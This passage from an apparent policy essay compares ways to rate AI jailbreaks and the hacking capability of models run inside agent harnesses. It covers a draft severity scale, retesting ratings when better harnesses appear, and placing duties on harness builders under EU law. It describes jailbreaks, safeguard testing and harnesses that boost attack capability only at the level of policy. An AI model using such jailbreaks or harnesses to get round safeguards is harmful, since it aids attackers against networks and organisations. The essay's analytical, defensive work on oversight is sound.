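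Effort lowers other parts of the score too. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, which is sensible for a scale meant to reflect how quickly a technique will spread. But that score could underrate a technique that a state has the patience to develop. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

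Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates would lack credibility. It also warns against repeating the problems of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws without considering whether anyone is exploiting them or how much harm they could do to a particular organisation. A jailbreak matters much more if the model can act on a company's live systems than if it only answers customers' questions.

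CNAS would give the government more control by having federal agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other models and judge its severity. One of its four criteria is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. This criterion would capture part of the harness's effect, because a technique that works once may fail over a long attack unless software keeps reapplying it. OpenAI reports that AISI used Codex to build such a harness while testing GPT-5.5's safeguards.

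### Reopening the rating

The draft jailbreak scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A model's rating could change in a similar way. The developer would test the model in the harnesses available at release, then retest it when a better one appeared. The rating could also fall once other public models performed as well in the same harness. The invented model would start with the lower rating, at 20% or 45%, and move to the higher rating if the developer learned of the six-month system and could test the model in it. If a state kept the system secret, the rating would stay too low.

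Reopening the rating does little for a model whose weights are already public. Even with a hosted model, a developer could delay retesting or define "a better harness" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. It could avoid both problems by committing in advance to a trigger and a deadline, such as retesting within 30 days of the release of any public harness that raises a comparable model's score by 20 points.

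The developer pays for the repeated tests, and sudden changes in access disrupt its customers. A regulator may also be able to intervene. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict their availability.

This design suits people who want a rating to reflect demonstrated performance. It works less well for people worried about state actors, because the most dangerous harnesses may never become public.

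### Rating the system and making its builder responsible

Under the last design, whoever builds the harness must assess the danger, rather than the model's developer. Riegler and colleagues argue that responsibility should go to the party that controls a system and can foresee what it will do. The model's developer can't test every harness that others might build, but a harness builder can test the finished system.

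They find support for this principle in three EU laws:

- Under the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that uses someone else's component must check it carefully and remains responsible for the security of the whole product, even if the component is free and open-source.
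- Under the Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer.

None of these laws clearly covers harness builders. Under July 2025 Commission guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Building a harness involves no training, so it would never reach that threshold.

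One objection is that the AI Act already covers anyone who puts an AI system into service. Riegler and colleagues reply that a company may use a harness only for internal tests, without putting it into service in the legal sense. The Act's rule on substantial modification also assumes that a high-risk system is already on the market, which may not be true of a general-purpose model. Companies that build on such models have some duties, but these mostly concern information and don't clearly include assessing hacking ability.

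The proposed duty would apply to people who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that build models into products, and buyers who test them. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore it. They see the duty as a way to make published figures accurate, and they would also keep restrictions on models.

In the worked example, the six-month system gets the higher rating and the model keeps the lower one. The model's developer doesn't have to add safeguards unless another rule applies the system's rating to the model. If a state builds the system, nobody reports it. The design therefore satisfies people who credit the engineers for the system's performance but offers little to those worried about state attackers.

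Riegler and colleagues also respond to two arguments for relying on restrictions:

- **Restrictions buy time for defenders.** They agree, but think the benefit is limited because rival models soon reach similar abilities. They also point out that the June restriction lasted less than three weeks. That is weak evidence, because the government chose to lift it. If open models trail the best closed ones by four months or more, restricting a leading model could still give defenders useful time.
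- **Most attackers lack the expertise to build a good harness.** They accept this for the typical attacker, but argue that the policy targets states and organised criminals, who can build one, and that a published harness removes the barrier for everyone else. This reply is weaker for attacks on monitored networks, where that expertise may stay scarce for longer.

They concede that the limits of a developer's own tests are also the best argument for restricting access, since caution is reasonable if the developer can't tell what others will get out of a model. They would therefore leave the developer with some duties, including describing its test conditions, monitoring hosted models, and testing especially hard before publishing weights.

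The harness builder pays for the assessment under this design. A security company could probably afford that, but a volunteer who shares an open-source tool might not. Builders could avoid the duty by keeping a harness internal. They could also publish it without a model, as the developer of Artex did, and argue that whoever connects a model has built the system.

Negligence law could shift some responsibility back to the model's developer. Wei notes that US courts consider whether a risk was foreseeable, and that cheap, simple modifications are easier to foresee. By that reasoning, the developer of the invented model should expect someone to spend a week on a harness, but might deny that it should have expected a six-month project. The one-week harness reaches only 45%, so the rating would again depend on how much engineering the developer had to anticipate.
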